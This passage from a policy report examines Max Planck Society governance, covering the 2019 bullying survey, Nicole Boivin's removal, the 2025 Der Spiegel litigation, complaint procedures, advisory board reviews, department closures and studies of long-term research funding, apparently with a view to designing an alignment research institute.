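Stratmann commissioned a survey of the whole Max Planck Society after these two cases. A team from the Fraunhofer Society ran it online from 13 February to 13 March 2019 and also interviewed 40 people. The Max Planck Society had 23,767 staff. Physics World reported that 12,349 took part and that 9,078 of those, or 38 per cent of all staff, gave usable answers.

The questionnaire defined bullying as repeated and persistent negative behaviour against people who have difficulty defending themselves. By that definition, 10.1 per cent of respondents said they had experienced it in the previous 12 months. When the question covered earlier years, the share was 17.5 per cent, which Chemistry World rounded up to one in five. Most described the bullying as occasional, and 3 per cent of respondents experienced it at least monthly. The table gives Schraudner and colleagues'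 results for the past year.

| Group | Reported bullying in the past 12 months |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 10.1% |
| Non-scientific staff | 11.8% |
| Scientific staff | 7.5% |
| Women | 12.0% |
| Men | 7.7% |
| German scientists | 6.3% |
| Scientists from other EU countries | 11.1% |

The Max Planck Society called its overall rate average in *Max-Planck-Gesellschaft publishes survey on work culture and work atmosphere* (2019), but that depends on the benchmark. Schraudner and colleagues mainly use 9.3 per cent, from studies that asked random samples of workers a similar question. They also cite about 20 per cent for staff at Oxford, Cambridge and University College London, and 7.9 per cent for Czech universities.

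The survey doesn't show that director-centred institutes have more bullying than other workplaces. Doctoral students didn't report significantly more bullying than group leaders did, and non-scientific staff, whose careers don't depend on authorship, reported more than scientists. In 2018 the society had denied any link between its hierarchy and harassment, and said that the Harnack principle describes only how it selects directors.

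But the survey couldn't rule out such a link either. Respondents weren't asked which institute they worked at, so a moderate average could hide a few very bad departments. Foreign staff were also under-represented, at 25.5 per cent of respondents compared with 35.5 per cent of the workforce, which may have made the rate for scientists too low.

The answers about who was involved and whether staff reported it are better evidence of a problem with power. Among those who had experienced bullying, 46 per cent said that their immediate superior was involved. Only 35 per cent had reported it, nearly half of them to their immediate superior. Of those who did not report it, 55 per cent thought that doing so would only make things worse and 35 per cent feared for their careers. Among scientific staff, 6.4 per cent said that in the past year someone had threatened not to extend their contract unless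 they complied with inappropriate demands.

### Nicole Boivin's removal in Jena

The archaeologist Nicole Boivin became a director at the society's institute for the science of human history in Jena in 2016. In October 2021, after an investigation of more than two years, Stratmann took away her leadership role. The Max Planck Society's *About today's decision by the Berlin Regional Court in the Boivin case* (2021) describes the investigating committee as independent, with equal numbers of men and women and of internal and external members. The committee found both scientific and non-scientific misconduct. A standing commission of scientists from all three Sections agreed and recommended that she lose her leadership role and some of her resources.

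The allegations concerned poor treatment of employees, poor supervision of doctoral students and the "unethical" takeover of a colleague's research project. Boivin disputes the findings and says she never bullied young researchers. In *Call for oversight of the Max Planck Society*, an open letter to the federal research minister, Boivin (2022) writes that she had complained in October 2018 of harassment by two male colleagues, and that Stratmann told her two weeks later that she was under investigation herself. She says that for two years nobody told her what she was accused of, and that the committee relied on anonymous allegations she had no reasonable way to answer.

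*Gender Bias*, Yerepouni News' republication of a Der Spiegel article, reports that the institute's scientific advisory board had praised Boivin's mentoring and that 16 of the 18 doctoral students in her department signed a letter supporting her. But Christina Warinner, the group leader whose project was in dispute, applauded the society for protecting women early in their careers. According to the institute's science coordinator, the investigators discounted the letters of support because they thought Boivin had pressured her staff, which the signatories denied. Because the students depended on Boivin, it was hard to tell whether their support was sincere. Their dependence could therefore harm a director with a good defence as well as the staff.

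On 6 December 2021 the Berlin Regional Court temporarily reinstated her. The court considered only whether the society had followed the right procedure, including the role of the Senate, and not the allegations. The Senate had discussed the removal that November but merely "taken note" of it.

Under German labour law, an employer who dismisses someone for serious misconduct must act within two weeks of learning the decisive facts. The society said that if it waited for the Senate, it could lose in the labour court, and if it acted at once, another court could find that it had bypassed the Senate.

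The society announced an appeal, but a vote by one of its governing bodies then led to Boivin's second removal. The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's page *Prof. Nicole Boivin* gives March 2022 as the end of her directorship and lists her as a research group leader. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations themselves. A new institute could avoid the procedural problem by letting its executive suspend a director immediately and requiring the supervisory body to meet within two weeks to confirm or lift the suspension.

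### The 2025 investigation and the Munich rulings

In March 2025 DW and Der Spiegel reported on interviews with more than 30 scientists. More than half said they had experienced or witnessed misconduct by senior scientific staff, often directors. Twenty had worked at one institute, and most of them made or supported allegations against the same director. One former doctoral researcher there said that the director threatened not to extend contracts if people didn't do as he asked, and that this frightened those from outside Europe, who needed a contract to stay. The society replied on the director's behalf that he couldn't confirm the statements a former postdoc attributed to him, and it declined to comment on anonymous allegations.

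The reporters also reviewed emails and confidential documents that were consistent with some of the accounts. The interviewees weren't a random sample, so their accounts can show how an abuse of power might work but not how common it is. In PostdocNet's 2024 survey, 8 per cent of postdocs said they had experienced bullying in their current post, mostly by other members of their group (*The Max Planck Survey Report 2024*).

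The society took Der Spiegel to court over its criticism of the complaints procedures. The Munich I Regional Court issued an injunction on 30 May 2025. On 16 December the Munich Higher Regional Court dismissed the magazine's appeal and upheld one by the society. Max Planck Society's *Court dismisses SPIEGEL’s appeal* (2026) lists what the courts decided:

- In a case from 2015–16, Der Spiegel misreported the role of a witness whom the complainant had named. The witness had in fact refused to comment on the substance of the allegations.
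- In a case from 2020–21, Der Spiegel wrote that a postdoc had reported allegations against his supervisor to the society's outside law firm. He hadn't told the firm about any of the incidents in the article or named his institute.
- Der Spiegel left out the society's actual answer to its questions and used other remarks that distorted the society's position.

Der Spiegel corrected its article and accepted the ruling as final in January 2026, so there was no main hearing. This summary comes from the winning side, but it is specific. According to the Max Planck Society, the magazine had based its criticism of the procedures on two cases, and the rulings remove both. The society adds that it couldn't investigate either case properly, because one complainant hadn't consented to a formal investigation and the other hadn't provided the necessary information.

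According to the society, the courts didn't decide whether any director had bullied anyone. Nor did they rule on DW's separate report or on how well the procedures work in other cases. Both complainants withheld information from the people who could have investigated. The society can fairly cite this in its defence, but withholding information would also be normal for someone afraid of losing a contract.

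### What happens to a complaint

Max Planck Society's *Reporting misconduct* sets out the current procedure:

1. A current or former employee, or an outside partner, contacts the Staff Unit Internal Investigations at the society's headquarters or the outside law firm. The person can do so anonymously, in English or German.
2. The unit or the firm checks whether the report is plausible, complete and consistent. It wants to know what happened, who was involved, where, when and how, and what documents exist. The firm doesn't investigate.
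3. The unit closes the matter, passes it to another office or recommends an investigation.
4. If the accused is a scientific member, as directors normally are, or the matter is especially serious, the unit investigates it centrally. Otherwise it hands the case to the institute, which must tell the society's management what it has done.
5. In a central investigation, the unit examines documents, takes statements and assesses the facts legally. The society's management makes the final decision.

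The Max Planck Society has separate rules of procedure for suspected misconduct by directors (*Verfahrensordnung bei Verdacht auf Fehlverhalten von Direktorinnen und Direktoren der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*). They cover scientific misconduct and other kinds, such as bullying. If an investigation finds misconduct, the standing commission that advised on Boivin's case recommends what to do.

### Anonymity and who investigates

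The society guarantees confidentiality only if the complainant also keeps quiet, and the law may require it to disclose a name to prosecutors. DW quotes an email in which the law firm told a postdoc that the process was confidential and anonymous, but that those involved would at some point "have to be named in one way or another". The firm's caveat was reasonable, because the accused can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is about, as Boivin objected in her own case. An outside investigator could learn the complainants' names and give the accused only the details needed for a reply, but in a group of six people even those details might reveal who had complained.

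Complaints about group leaders who aren't scientific members normally stay at the institute, whose managing director may have hired the accused or work closely with them. DW describes a former doctoral researcher who reported misconduct in 2022 and learned that the unit would forward his report to the managing director. When he asked the unit not to send it in that form, he was told that his request had formally ended the process. The society declined to discuss the case and said it grants anonymity and confidentiality.

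The central unit is more distant from an accused director, but it belongs to the society's administration. The president negotiates directors' appointments, so an embarrassing finding can reflect badly on the people who have to act on it. The Federal Court of Audit's complaint that the president supervises himself applies here too.

According to PostdocNet, postdocs who reported bullying were generally dissatisfied with the process. PhDnet's *Statement on DW and Der Spiegel Reportage on Power Abuse* (2025) calls for better confidentiality. Both networks still encourage researchers to use the existing channels.

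### Case numbers and women directors

DW asked the society how many reports the investigations unit had received and how many had led to an investigation or disciplinary action. The society replied that the figures weren't public. Schraudner and colleagues had recommended in 2019 that the society publish the number and type of complaints every year.

Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the society treats women directors more harshly than men. The directors in the Garching, Leipzig and Jena cases were all women, although only about 18 per cent of the society's directors were women in 2021. Physics World's *Max Planck Society responds to gender discrimination allegations* (2021) reports that 145 women scientists expressed concern about Boivin's demotion in an open letter that year. The Nobel laureate Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard argued that if the society had treated men and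 women equally, it would have exposed and punished five times as many men.

Boivin writes that the society sanctioned three women directors in the Human Sciences Section within a few years, and that two of them lost their posts. This left 13 women among 61 directors. At the same rate, about ten of the 48 men would have been sanctioned. The society has said that such calculations have no basis, but it hasn't published the number of men it sanctioned.

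Even that number wouldn't prove discrimination, because staff may complain more readily about women than about men, or the two groups may behave differently. The society would have to publish separate figures for complaints, investigations and sanctions, each broken down by sex, to show at which stage any difference arises. For now the suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Warinner also points out that the people who needed protection in Jena included young women.

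### Remedies for dependence

Splitting supervision between several people would reduce a student's dependence on the director earliest. The society already has thesis advisory committees, in which other scientists follow a student's progress, but in 2019 not every institute used them. A committee can notice trouble early, and its members can write references. It helps much less if the director picks all its members and alone decides on the student's contract. At an alignment institute, the student could choose one member from outside, and the committee could decide on contract extensions.

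If a contract covers the whole expected length of a doctorate, a director can't threaten not to renew it partway through. The institute then has to rely on a probation period or ordinary dismissal when a student isn't making progress. Such a minimum contract length is different from a legal limit on the total time a researcher may spend in temporary posts. Many postdocs told PostdocNet that such limits, without more permanent jobs, merely force people to leave Germany. The institute could also keep a small fund so that a researcher can change supervisors and keep the same contract, data and authorship rights. Many AI researchers could find a well-paid job elsewhere, but someone whose residence permit depends on the current contract may not have time to look.

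Proposals for outside investigators have unusually broad support. PostdocNet wants outsiders on the committees that handle reports. Boivin, who was accused in such a case, wants a public body to supervise procedures and cites agencies in the Netherlands and Sweden as models. A government could misuse such a body to remove a director whose findings it disliked. The investigators should therefore answer jointly to several research organisations rather than to a ministry, and have no say over research topics or results.

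ETH Zurich's experience is a warning against expecting too much from sanctions and outside investigations. *ETH professor allegedly harassed employees* (Hüsser, 2026) summarises Swiss reporting on a professor whom the university temporarily barred from supervising doctoral students in 2019 and sent to two years of leadership coaching. Former employees said that the problems continued, while the professor rejected the main accusations. In 2025 an external office examined a new complaint and didn't find enough evidence to support it. Outside investigators can make a decision more credible to both sides, but they can't supply evidence that frightened witnesses withhold.

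Publishing statistics is the easiest remedy. The society has more than 300 directors and could publish figures combined over several years without identifying anyone. An alignment institute with three directors couldn't, because even a single sanction would be easy to trace to one of them. It could pool its figures with those of similar institutes, or ask the outside investigators to state each year whether they received the cases they should have and whether management acted on their findings.

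## Reviewing institutes and closing departments

Max Planck directors stay for about 20 years on average, and few leave because of a complaint, so the society needs other ways to change direction. Outside scientists review every institute every few years, but their reviews seldom force a change. The society can make much larger changes when a director retires and it decides what to do with the department, though that may not happen for two decades.

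### Who sits on an advisory board

The Max Planck Society introduced regular reviews when it reformed its statutes in 1972, well before other German research organisations. Under its *Rules for Scientific Advisory Boards and Guidelines for Evaluation* (2023), an institute's scientific advisory board normally has 5 to 15 members. They are internationally recognised scientists, as a rule from outside the society, and at least 30 per cent should be women. The rules discourage appointing retired scientists and exclude people from neighbouring institutions. Some members should work in areas further from the institute's own research.

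The institute proposes at least two candidates for each vacancy on the board. The vice president for the institute's Section checks them for bias and can reject names or add others. The president makes the final choice and may depart from the list. Members serve six years, with one possible extension of three, and about a third of the board should be new at each meeting.

The conflict-of-interest rules normally exclude relatives, anyone in a current or planned close collaboration, and anyone who worked under or supervised one of the scientists in the past six years. Co-authors from the same period are considered case by case. A stricter rule might leave nobody competent to judge in a small field, but the present one allows a board to include several former co-authors.

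Recruiting board members from abroad slightly widens the pool of reviewers. At the Max Planck Institute for Heart and Lung Research, more than half of the board's members come from other countries. But even an international field can be small and close-knit, and the president still starts from a list of candidates that the institute writes.

### What the board sees

A board normally meets every three years. The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics lists visits in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Institutes in transition can have a two-year cycle, and the president can order an extra review.

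Before the visit, the institute writes a status report, with up to ten pages for each department and five for each junior research group. The report covers results, plans, staff and money, and responds to the previous board's recommendations. The institute marks at most five publications in each list as the most important, and citation counts are optional. The board then spends several days at the institute, where it hears talks, speaks to the directors individually and can meet doctoral students and postdocs. The vice president should attend the visit but leaves before the board's final discussion.

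The chair sends the report to the president within two months and must include any dissenting opinions. If the board finds something especially serious, the chair adds a confidential letter, which the institute's directors don't receive as a group. The matter must be discussed with the person concerned, and the main report must at least allude to it. The president then asks the directors for a detailed reply.

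The board gets most of its information from the people it is judging. The managing director also drafts the timetable, though the chair can change it. The conversations with junior staff are therefore important, but they don't always reveal problems. In Leipzig, a staff statement to the board alerted the society to the allegations, but in Jena the board had praised Nicole Boivin's mentoring.

### Comparing related institutes

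Every second review is an "extended evaluation", and these usually take place six years apart. The president groups institutes with similar subjects into a research field and appoints at least two outside scientists as rapporteurs. According to the Max Planck Society's *Scientific Advisory Boards*, the rapporteurs attend all the board meetings in the field but don't make their own assessment of each scientist.

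Afterwards they meet the chairs of the boards, the vice president and the head of the Section. This commission compares the institutes with others abroad and can recommend moving money from one institute to another. The vice president presents the results to the Senate.

The rapporteurs are probably the best safeguard against a lenient board, because someone who has watched several boards can tell which ones asked hard questions. They also have fewer ties to the institutes. They must not have served on a board in that field in the previous six years, and where possible each serves as rapporteur only once. Their report still goes to the vice president, who comes from one of the society's Sections and chairs the commission.

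### What a poor report costs

If a board's judgement in an extended evaluation is clearly negative, the Executive Committee can cut the department's budget on the president's proposal. The cut is normally no more than 25 per cent. *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG*, by the historians Jaromír Balcar and Jürgen Renn, dates this sanction to 1998, when the society also allowed cuts of up to 50 per cent for repeated failure.

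A department with a budget of 2 million euros a year could thus lose 500,000. But if its director started work in 2027, the first ordinary review would come in about 2030 and the first extended one perhaps not until 2033. If the department was already doing badly in 2030, the board could give advice, but under the usual timetable a cut would have to wait another three years.

Each directorship is reviewed every seven years, but Balcar and Renn find that the review has usually been a formality. The reformers of 1972 had hoped to use it to plan research, but the scientific members got them to weaken it. If a scientist loses a directorship, the rules that the Max Planck Society (1974) adopted let the Executive Committee set the resources for the scientist's further research, in agreement with the scientist and the institute's management.

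The sanctions are deliberately mild. The review rules explicitly preserve directors' right to choose their topics, because a board that could order a change of topic would in effect be running the department. A tenured director whose budget has been cut by a quarter can therefore continue a failing programme until retirement.

### Are the reports too kind?

In June 2026 the Max Planck Institut für Kohlenforschung, a coal research institute in Mülheim, announced that its advisory board had "once again" given it the highest marks. The announcement, *The institute wins over the advisory board* (2026), also says that readers can download the board's reports. This is unusually open, because the Max Planck Society's rules treat such reports as confidential.

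One institute's good review is weak evidence about the others, and institutes with poor reviews have less reason to announce them. Good reviews could also mean that the society chooses its directors well. But a board has reason to be lenient when the institute helped to nominate it and it reports in confidence on eminent colleagues.

Reviews of other German institutes in the 1990s were harsher. From 1995 the Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments, evaluated the "Blue List" institutes, the forerunners of the Leibniz Association, and recommended closing some of them. Balcar and Renn describe panic at those institutes, while the Max Planck Society, whose own boards dated back two decades, stayed calm. When the heads of government decided in 1996 to have the society and the DFG evaluated too, the two organisations managed to prevent the Science Council from carrying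 out the evaluation.

The Blue List institutes may have been weaker, so the comparison doesn't prove that Max Planck boards are lenient. The number of departments whose budgets the Max Planck Society has cut since 1998 would be better evidence.

### When a director retires

In 1949 the society stopped appointing directors for life, and since then they have normally left office at 68. According to Balcar, the society must decide at each retirement whether to continue the department, give it a new field or close it. Because the society has one central budget, it can move the money from a closed department to a different institute. It also teaches no curriculum, so it doesn't have to keep a subject going for students.

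Even so, directors have often wanted a successor. At a Section meeting in 1959, the biochemist Otto Warburg asked sarcastically whether everyone who had observed fleas had to have a successor. In 1966 the Scientific Council adopted a rule, nicknamed the "Lex Heisenberg", that took away departing directors' vote on their succession and required the society to consider closure each time a director left. Heisenberg still tried to choose his successor a few years later.

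The Max Planck Society has a little over 300 directors, who stay for about 20 years, so it can expect roughly 15 to leave each year. Its *Management Report for the 2023 Financial Year* lists 14 new scientific members, close to that rate. At 15 a year, about 90 directorships would fall vacant during Patrick Cramer's first six-year term as president, which began in 2023. In his inaugural speech, *Rede des neuen Präsidenten Patrick Cramer*, he said that his predecessor had renewed the society with more than a hundred appointments. An appointment renews the society only if the new director works on something new.

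In 2025 the core grant grew by about 13 million euros in real terms, which would pay for only a few new departments. Most of the funding for new fields therefore has to come from old ones.

The society faced the same problem in the 1970s, when its growth stopped, and it closed departments and whole institutes to free up money. Its president, Reimar Lüst, relied on a Senate committee that included the heads of the main French and British research bodies and a state secretary from the federal research ministry. The committee sometimes overrode the Sections. On the advice of its foreign members, the society set up clinical research groups that the molecular biologists in the Section would probably have blocked. Lüst's successor, Heinz Staab, had little interest in redistribution, and the committee lost its influence after 1984. The closures of this period seem to have depended more on a shortage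 of money and a determined president than on the boards' reports.

### Starnberg: closing an institute

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas joined Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker as a director of the Starnberg institute in 1971, two years after its founding. Their research ranged from the danger of nuclear war to the problems of modern states. When von Weizsäcker retired in 1980, the society closed his department and kept Habermas's part as an institute for the social sciences.

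The new arrangement lasted about a year. Some of von Weizsäcker's former staff went to the labour courts to keep their jobs, which meant Habermas might have to take on researchers he hadn't chosen. He resigned in 1981 and the society closed the institute, 12 years after founding it.

The institute had political opponents as well as scientific critics, so its closure isn't clear evidence that the society can recognise and end weak research. It is better evidence of how much such an institute depends on its directors. The society didn't give up the social sciences. In 1984 it founded an institute in Cologne under the sociologist Renate Mayntz, but with a different programme from the Starnberg group's.

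### Jena: keeping the institute and changing the subject

The society kept an institute in Jena but changed its subject twice. It opened the institute in 1993 to study economic systems, as part of its expansion into eastern Germany, and later renamed it the institute of economics. By 2014 the remaining directors had reached retirement age. The society changed the institute's subject to the science of human history, with Johannes Krause, a geneticist, and Russell Gray, who studies the evolution of languages, as directors.

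This second programme lasted only eight years in Jena. Krause and Gray moved to the society's institute for evolutionary anthropology in Leipzig in 2020, and Boivin's directorship ended in March 2022. That year the institute took up geoanthropology, the study of how humans have changed the Earth, under Renn as founding director.

The society thus kept a site in a state that had wanted one, and Krause and Gray could continue their work in Leipzig. Converting an institute is less wasteful than closing it and building another. But the change was much harder on anyone who had built a career on the old subject, because an economist can't become a geneticist when the institute changes fields.

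### Renewal from within

The new fields that Balcar and Renn trace to existing research could start small. The society's institute for quantum optics, for example, grew out of a project group on lasers. Adolf Butenandt, then the society's president, told the Senate in 1965 that institutes with several departments could keep up with science continuously, instead of changing abruptly every 20 years with a new director.

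This kind of renewal favours fields that are already strong. Even the expansion of the 1990s drew mainly on existing institutes, and the society invested heavily in whichever fields were fashionable when it had money to spend. In the biology and medicine Section, molecular biologists pushed out almost all agricultural and clinical research and left little room for the study of animal behaviour. The rival camps even denied that one another's work was science. The lawyers in the humanities Section had designed their departments to complement one another, so they usually looked for a successor who would fill the gap a departing director left.

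Renn and Balcar conclude that the checks that made the Max Planck Society resilient could also make it resistant to innovation. Their criticism is more convincing because Renn, a Max Planck director since 1994, has reason to think well of the system. Alignment research would be at a disadvantage in a society that resisted innovation, because it has few senior scientists in the Sections to argue for it.

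### Staff who lose their posts

A director who loses a department keeps a position, but its staff have no comparable right. Permanent staff have some protection under German employment law, because an employer that abolishes a job must normally offer the employee a suitable vacancy elsewhere in the organisation. The society is the legal employer at most of its institutes, so the vacancy could be at a distant institute, and a technician in Starnberg might have had to move to Hamburg.

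Researchers on fixed-term contracts usually have to leave when the contract runs out, however good their work is. Retirement dates are known years ahead, so the society can avoid starting a four-year doctorate in a department with two years left, but a director may resign or be removed without such notice. A new institute's fund for researchers who change supervisors could also cover people whose department closes.

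### Fixed terms and sunset clauses

Other organisations set the end date in advance. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg limits most of its scientists, including group leaders, to nine years. The DFG funds its collaborative research centres, which are large joint projects at universities, for at most 12 years. These limits free money on a predictable date without anyone having to tell an eminent colleague that the work is poor. However, they end good research along with bad, and a scientist with three years left has little reason to start a difficult project.

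The Leibniz Association takes a middle course. Its institutes continue by default, but external reviewers evaluate each one at least every seven years and can recommend closing it. The governments can stop the joint funding after a bad review, and they have acted on recommendations to close institutes.

The same difference matters for an alignment institute with enemies in government or industry. If a sunset clause ended the whole institute after ten years, a hostile minister would only have to wait for it to expire. The founders could instead put the time limit on departments. Each director would get about ten years, with one possible renewal after a review by outsiders whom the institute hadn't nominated. The institute would continue if any one department closed, and it could move into a new field without waiting 20 years for a director to retire.

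## Judging whether long-term autonomous funding produces better research

An advisory board can judge whether a department does good work, but it can't know whether the same people would have done worse on ordinary project grants. The case for funding director-centred institutes depends on that comparison. The comparison is hard to make because the institutes recruit scientists who have already succeeded, and who would look productive even if long-term money and freedom made no difference.

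### Why a count of Nobel prizes can't settle it

Suppose a research society appoints 100 directors and five later win a Nobel prize, while only one in 200 professors at good universities wins one. The directors then win ten times as often. The table gives two explanations that fit these figures equally well.

| | The society only picks well | The funding also helps |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a prize without the society's funding | 5% | 2.5% |
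| Average chance with it | 5% | 5% |
| Expected winners among 100 directors | 5 | 5 |
| Expected winners if the same 100 had stayed at universities | 5 | 2.5 |

In the first case the funding adds nothing, and in the second it doubles the number of prizes. The cases differ only in the last row, which nobody can observe because the 100 directors did not stay at universities. A larger count of prizes wouldn't show which explanation is right, since both could be scaled up to match it.

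Even with a perfect comparison group, prize counts would depend a lot on chance. If 100 equally good scientists each had a 2.5 per cent chance of winning a prize, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that five or more won. Prizes also come late, often for work that the winner did before becoming a director.

A better study therefore needs to include scientists who were just as promising but were funded differently. For the Max Planck Society, the obvious comparison group is finalists who turned down a post and people whom a Section narrowly rejected. The society has the records but doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

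### Long-term funding of people in American biology

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) comes closest to testing whether long-term autonomous funding produces better research. It compares biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with those on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder in the field. HHMI is an American charity that pays selected scientists while they remain at their universities. In the period studied, it appointed them for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. The NIH grants were shorter, tied to a described project, and harder to renew if the project failed.

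The study compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The economists weighted the prize winners so that their earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent of papers by 96 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more flops, papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect bigger risks to produce both more hits and more flops, and a selection effect alone wouldn't obviously do so.

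The weighting can only balance recorded differences between the scientists. HHMI's reviewers read the candidates' plans and may have spotted promise that earlier publications didn't show. HHMI also gave its investigators more money, and its prestige could have attracted citations by itself. Azoulay later examined the effect of prestige with Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang, using papers that the scientists had published before their appointment. Citations to those papers rose only slightly and briefly afterwards, so prestige probably explains a small part of the result.

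The study is good evidence for funding people instead of projects. It is weaker evidence for the Max Planck model, because HHMI does not found institutes around its scientists and could decline to renew these investigators after five years. Max Planck directors stay for about 20 years, and the HHMI result does not show whether the second decade is worth paying for.

### Core funding and novelty in Japan

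Japan offers a different comparison, because many professors there have both a small core grant from their university and competitive project grants. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) used a survey of 1,399 university and hospital researchers who had published papers between 2001 and 2006. Each respondent estimated where the money for one project had come from. Wang, Lee and Walsh counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, and as core-funded otherwise.

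They measured novelty by the journals that a paper cites. For every pair of journals among its references, they calculated

commonness = observed number of such pairs ÷ number expected by chance

across all papers of that year. A pair that turns up 10 times when chance would produce 100 has a commonness of 0.1. They sorted each paper's pairs, took the value a tenth of the way up from the rarest, and used its negative logarithm as the novelty score. A paper that connects distant fields scores high, although a new idea argued from familiar sources would score low.

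The table shows the difference between competitively funded and core-funded papers after adjusting for field, year, number of authors and similar factors. The last column shows the scores converted back into commonness.

| Lead researcher | Difference in novelty score | Unusual journal pairs in competitively funded papers |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.35 | 30% less common |
| Associate or full professor | +0.60 | 45% less common |
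| Assistant professor | −0.34 | 40% more common |
| Men | +0.40 | 33% less common |
| Women | −0.55 | 73% more common |

Competitive funding was associated with more novel work overall, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had expected, but with less novel work among junior researchers and women. The overall difference is modest, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The result for women is less certain, because they led only about 5 per cent of the projects and the difference from men was not statistically significant under other definitions of competitive funding.

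The result for junior researchers could arise because grant panels rejected their unusual ideas or because the grants made them more cautious. To separate these effects, the study's researchers divided the projects into those that had gone largely to plan and those that had changed course. The grant can hardly have altered a project that went to plan, so any difference there should come from selection. For junior researchers, the difference was −0.20 in projects that went to plan and −1.26 in those that changed. This suggests that panels were less receptive to juniors' novel ideas and that the grants then made juniors more cautious, though the study's researchers call their assumptions "perhaps heroic".

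Core funding in Japan was also tiny by Max Planck standards. A professor's chair received roughly 25,000 dollars a year for research, enough to test an idea but not to build a department. The results held when the researchers controlled for project budget, so budget size alone doesn't explain them.

These findings raise a problem for director-centred institutes, because directors are senior. Senior researchers in Japan did more novel work when they had to compete for funding, while junior researchers seemed to benefit from core funding. In a Max Planck department, junior researchers receive core funding only through the director. If the Japanese findings apply there, the value of a core grant depends heavily on how much of it junior researchers can spend on their own ideas.

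### What successful groups had in common

Case studies measure an effect less well but show better how it might work. *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research* (Heinze, Shapira and colleagues, 2009) examines 20 highly creative achievements in nanotechnology and human genetics in Europe and the United States, chosen from expert nominations and prize winners. It draws on 44 interviews about the conditions in which each one came about.

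Flexible core funds were highly important in eight of the 20 cases and had some influence in another seven. Scientists valued being able to move money to whatever looked promising that month. One group leader explained that anyone who changes fields needs about five years to build enough credibility to win grants. Others said that funders wanted preliminary results, which nobody entering a new field has. This supports Arturo Zychlinsky's point about Nüsslein-Volhard's move from flies to fish. But other researchers managed by using many small grants imaginatively, so core funding was helpful but not essential.

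Group size mattered more often. Small groups, typically of six to eight researchers including students, were highly influential in 15 cases. Their leaders still worked on the science, and other specialists and good equipment were close by. The large studies of publications support this finding. Williams's *Bigger Is Not Always Better for Team Science* describes an analysis of tens of millions of papers and patents in which small teams more often broke with existing work, while large ones developed it. In 2019 the Max Planck Society had about 80 staff per director. Many of them are technicians and administrators, but a director can hardly lead a department of that size as one small group.

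Half of the achievements came from early-career scientists, which fits the Japanese results. An institute that gives its best-funded posts only to people with long records would have passed over these scientists at the time.

Heinze and colleagues studied only successes, so their sample leaves out groups that had flexible money but produced nothing of note. They also say that they couldn't separate the effect of the setting from that of the researchers' talent. If unsuccessful groups are just as likely to have core funding, then that funding doesn't explain the successes.

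### Rockefeller and the German institutes

The historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth tried to deal with this problem by including a control group of respected organisations that had rarely made major biomedical discoveries. *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) draws on case studies in about 200 research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. He defined a major discovery by the recognition it received, including Nobel prizes, several other awards and, for the years up to 1940, places on the Nobel committees' shortlists. He credited the organisations where the work was done, which avoids rewarding an institute for hiring someone already famous.

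Organisations with repeated discoveries could appoint scientists and start new lines of research without outside approval. They could also change direction quickly and brought different kinds of biologists, chemists and physicists into regular contact. Their leaders actively chose people and criticised work without discouraging anyone. Rockefeller University in New York, formerly the Rockefeller Institute that Harnack had held up as an example, came first. According to Hollingsworth (2012), in *Institutionalizing Excellence in Biomedical Research*, it had more major breakthroughs in biomedical science than all the Kaiser Wilhelm and Max Planck institutes combined.

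That comparison suggests that autonomy is not enough, since the German directors had a great deal of it. Hollingsworth would attribute the gap to structure, because Rockefeller had no departments divided by discipline and mixed its scientists better, whereas a Max Planck institute consists of departments that can each work alone. History also explains part of the gap, since the Kaiser Wilhelm Society dismissed many of its scientists after 1933 and its successor had little money until the mid-1950s. Two of the awards that Hollingsworth counts, the Lasker and Horwitz prizes, are American, and his figures leave out physics and most of chemistry, where the German institutes were strong.

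Another weakness of the method is that an institute's success may affect how its scientists describe it. Scientists at a place known for its discoveries will praise its leaders and its lively lunch conversations, while those at a less successful place may describe the same conversations as a distraction. Hollingsworth recommended founding more than two dozen small institutes next to universities but independent of them. The Santa Fe Institute, which published the proposal, is also one of his examples of success.

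### Whole countries, and how thinly to spread the money

Ulf Sandström and Peter van den Besselaar compared the efficiency of national research systems in 2018. Because countries count research spending differently, they compared changes rather than levels, measuring how much a country's output of highly cited papers grew for each percentage increase in funding. Neither competition for grants nor university autonomy explained the differences in efficiency well. The efficient systems tended to have high core funding, thorough evaluation of completed work, and university managements with little power over professors. Less efficient systems controlled research beforehand, through project competitions or strong managers.

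The pattern looks a lot like the Max Planck arrangement of core grants followed by advisory board reviews. But it comes from a few countries that differ in many other ways, and Sandström and van den Besselaar asked for better data. An earlier comparison by Otto Auranen and Mika Nieminen, cited by Wang and colleagues, found no clear link between how competitive a country's funding was and how efficiently it produced papers.

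The amount of money per scientist is a separate matter. In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020), Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen reviewed 92 papers and found that in much of the empirical work, output rose more slowly than grant size or stopped rising. These diminishing returns are more convincing because panels tend to give the largest grants to the strongest scientists, which should make large grants look more effective than they are. But most of these studies count papers and citations, which undervalues a single expensive result that many cheap projects couldn't have produced.

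The health economists Amitabh Chandra and Connie Xu give nearly the opposite advice, based on data about life scientists who changed employer. The Harvard Kennedy School reports their estimate that institutions account for between 50 and 60 per cent of a scientist's output. Output rose when scientists moved to more productive institutions, and Chandra and Xu think it fell when scientists left them. They would therefore give the most productive institutions money that isn't tied to a particular scientist. Harvard, their own university, ranks near the top of that group.

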